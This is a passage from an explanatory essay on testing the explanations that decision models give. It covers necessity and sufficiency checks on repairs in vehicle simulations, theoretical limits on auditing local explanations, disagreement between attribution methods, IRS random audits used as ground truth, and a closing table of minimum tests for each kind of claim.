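- Necessity: return the changed values of one input signal to their original values and run the simulation again. If the vehicle fails again, the change to that signal was necessary.
- Sufficiency: keep the changed values, replace all the other values with random ones, and repeat this 50 times. The score is the share of runs that pass.

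These are the averages over the three simulations:

| Search method and model | Proposed repairs that worked | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest passing test, model tree | 91% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Nearest passing test, random forest | 61% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Genetic algorithm, model tree | 77% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Genetic algorithm, random forest | 70% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Random search, model tree | 61% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
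| Random search, random forest | 46% | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The genetic algorithm with a model tree found the fewest repairs overall, proposing none for most of the failing tests. Random search found the next fewest, but it typically changed very little, so its repairs contained few unnecessary parts. Borrowing values from the nearest passing test tends to change many values at once, and in the five-car simulation this method's necessity score with the model tree was only 0.13. In the other two simulations, it changed every value, which left nothing to vary in the sufficiency test, so its sufficiency scores of 0.88 and 0.92 come only from the five-car simulation.

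The necessity averages also look too high. Every combination scored a perfect 1.00 on cruise control, but the example for that system mentions only one input signal, the acceleration of the car in front. If that is the only input, undoing the change recreates the original failing test, so the score had to be 1.00.

Undoing a whole signal can also hide unnecessary changes. In the transmission example, the engine exceeded its speed limit within the first 10 seconds. The repair lowered the throttle at the start and again after about 36 seconds, and changed the brake after about 17 seconds. If the requirement covers only the first 10 seconds, the brake change and the second throttle change were unnecessary. The necessity test would detect the unnecessary brake change but not the unnecessary throttle change, because it undoes both throttle changes together.

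The opposite error occurs when either of two changes is enough on its own to make the vehicle work. Undoing only one leaves the vehicle working, so neither seems necessary, just as repairing either of two faults left the alarm sounding. Undoing changes in groups as well as one at a time avoids this error.

The sufficiency scores aren't compared with how often random inputs pass without the change. If most of them pass anyway, a useless change will get a high score. Ghazal and colleagues had searched for failing tests, so random inputs may pass much more often than their test set suggests. For example, suppose the company orders a review if its weekly score reaches 65, and exposure is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9. Reducing alerts from 3 to 1 avoids the review whenever exposure is below 5, which gives a sufficiency of 50%. With 3 alerts, the company avoids the review only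 when exposure is 0, or 10% of the time. The figure to report is the increase in the chance of avoiding a review, which is 40 percentage points.

### What an outside auditor can check

All these tests require running the system on chosen inputs. A vendor may refuse to allow this to protect its model, and offer only past decisions with their explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove a limit on what an auditor can learn from such data.

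A local explanation can be defined as a region around a case and a simple rule meant to describe the model within it, for example "accounts with 7 to 9 months of service and at least three devices get flagged". To check the rule, the auditor looks at other accounts in the collection that fall within the region and counts how often the model's output differs from the rule's. The auditor does this to estimate what share of the explanations have too many such differences.

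The region may contain almost no other cases. If it covers 1 in 10,000 accounts, a random collection of 10,000 will contain about one account from the region, and the auditor would need about a million to get a hundred. The theorem shows that pooling weak evidence from many regions doesn't help enough. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of simple explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, unless the collection's size is at least roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of cases covered by the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with a collection proportional in size to 1/λ, so the limit is close to the best possible.

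They then show that regions can be extremely small. In their example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any straight-line rule within a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that share is less than one case in a billion.

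Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. This conclusion is convincing for images and other data with many inputs, but their own method shows that an audit can work for a score with a few factors and broad rules. Their theorem also doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't state a region or a rule. This is hardly an advantage for SHAP, since the auditor has no definite local rule to check.

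They suggest giving a third-party auditor more access, such as to the model's parameters or training data, but don't say exactly what would be enough. Permission to run the model on chosen inputs would already help a lot. The auditor could make up 100 accounts within the region, however rare such accounts are, and compare the model's decisions with the rule. It would still be hard to know which made-up accounts are realistic.

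Some explanations are much easier to use in an audit than others. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decisions depend on a particular factor. Without explanations, the auditor can run the model on pairs of cases that differ only in that factor. If the decision changes in 1% of such pairs, the auditor needs to test about 300 random pairs to have a 95% chance of finding a change.

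For a model that applies a threshold to a weighted sum, one truthful counterfactual explanation is enough to show an auditor whether the model uses a given input. The week with 3 alerts and an exposure of 4 scored 80, against a threshold of 65. If fractions are allowed, the counterfactual is the nearest point on the boundary, which has 1.8 alerts and an exposure of 3.4. Alerts fall by 1.2 and exposure by 0.6, the same 2-to-1 ratio as their weights. Tickets don't change, which shows that the formula doesn't use them. But the auditor must already know that the model is a weighted sum, and Yadav and colleagues assume here that the model's owner answers honestly.

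Honesty matters, because people can build models that mislead explanation tools.

### When methods disagree

Comparing the results of several methods doesn't replace these tests. Disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a method is wrong. For instance, interventional and conditional removal gave different results for tickets because they measure different things.

When methods disagree, a sensible first step is to check whether they use the same baseline and remove factors in the same way. If they do, one of them may be using too small a sample, and a larger sample should bring their results together. If the methods differ by design, the analyst can choose the one that fits the question or find an input for which they imply different results.

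Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the eight variants of the Shapley value fell into families that ranked factors similarly. The variant with a baseline of zeros agreed poorly with those that draw replacement values from real records. Two methods from the same family share most of their assumptions, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Methods can agree fully and still mislead. Every complete method gave months of service the same positive contribution, although another month would have lowered the score. Agreement also can't show what caused the harm, since the methods may all be describing the same score.

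### Tax audits as an answer key

For most harms, nobody can observe how much each factor contributed. Tax under-reporting is a useful exception, because the total is the sum of the errors on each line of the return. An auditor who checks every line finds both the total and the error on each line.

Researchers at Stanford studied explanation methods with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. They took line-by-line audits of randomly selected taxpayers and divided one component of each person's total under-reporting into the misreporting on each of its lines. They then tested whether the methods could recover these amounts. For comparison, they also estimated the misreporting on each line directly and considered simple rules.

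The explanations improved with the underlying model, but they failed to capture the true risk of each line even when the model was theoretically perfect. The researchers say that direct estimates may be more accurate and that simple rules often overlook the complexity of the risk. The study's abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the explanation methods, so readers can't tell from it how large the errors were or whether some methods did much better than others.

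It may seem odd that a perfect model could have misleading explanations. Here is a made-up case. Half of all small businesses claim large vehicle expenses, and the claims are honest. The same businesses each hide $6,000 of cash sales, while the others hide nothing. A model that predicts $6,000 for every business with large vehicle expenses and $0 for the rest is never wrong. The average prediction is $3,000, so for a business with large vehicle expenses, the attribution is:

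| Line on the return | Contribution to the prediction | Amount misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle expenses | $3,000 | $0 |
| Cash sales | $0 | $6,000 |

The attribution describes the model correctly and would pass every test of the calculation. But an inspector who used it to choose which line to check would look at the vehicle expenses and find nothing wrong. With a second model, trained to predict only the misreporting on cash sales, the inspector would check the right line. The contributions also add up to $3,000 instead of $6,000 because they explain a difference from the average.

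The random selection makes this a much better test than one based on ordinary audits, since tax authorities usually audit returns that already look suspicious. The IRS runs a research programme of random audits, and Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* describes a set of nearly 72,000 returns from it that a different study used. Even with random selection, "true" misreporting here means whatever the auditors found. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) shows that random audits underestimate evasion by the richest taxpayers, because they miss most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. An explanation that correctly pointed to one of these could therefore be marked wrong.

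Direct estimates seem the better choice for an authority that wants to know which lines to check, but they require records of the misreporting on each line, which are expensive to collect. An authority that knows only the totals can't train models to make these estimates or check whether its explanations point to the right lines.

### The minimum test for each claim

| Claim | Minimum test |
|---|---|
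| These contributions account for the score | Reproduce the score and the baseline score, then check the sum |
| Changing this input would change the score by this amount | Predict the result, then run an input for which a wrong explanation would predict something else |
| The model relies on these factors most | Remove them using the explanation's own baseline and compare with a random order; try the method on a model whose factors are known |
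| This change would have altered the result | Undo each part, alone and in groups; then vary everything else, with and without the change |
| A vendor's explanations match its model | Have an independent auditor run the model on inputs of the auditor's choice |
| This factor accounts for this part of the harm | Compare the contributions with separate measurements of the parts |
| Acting on this factor would reduce the harm | Run a randomised trial, or estimate the effect from a causal model with stated assumptions |
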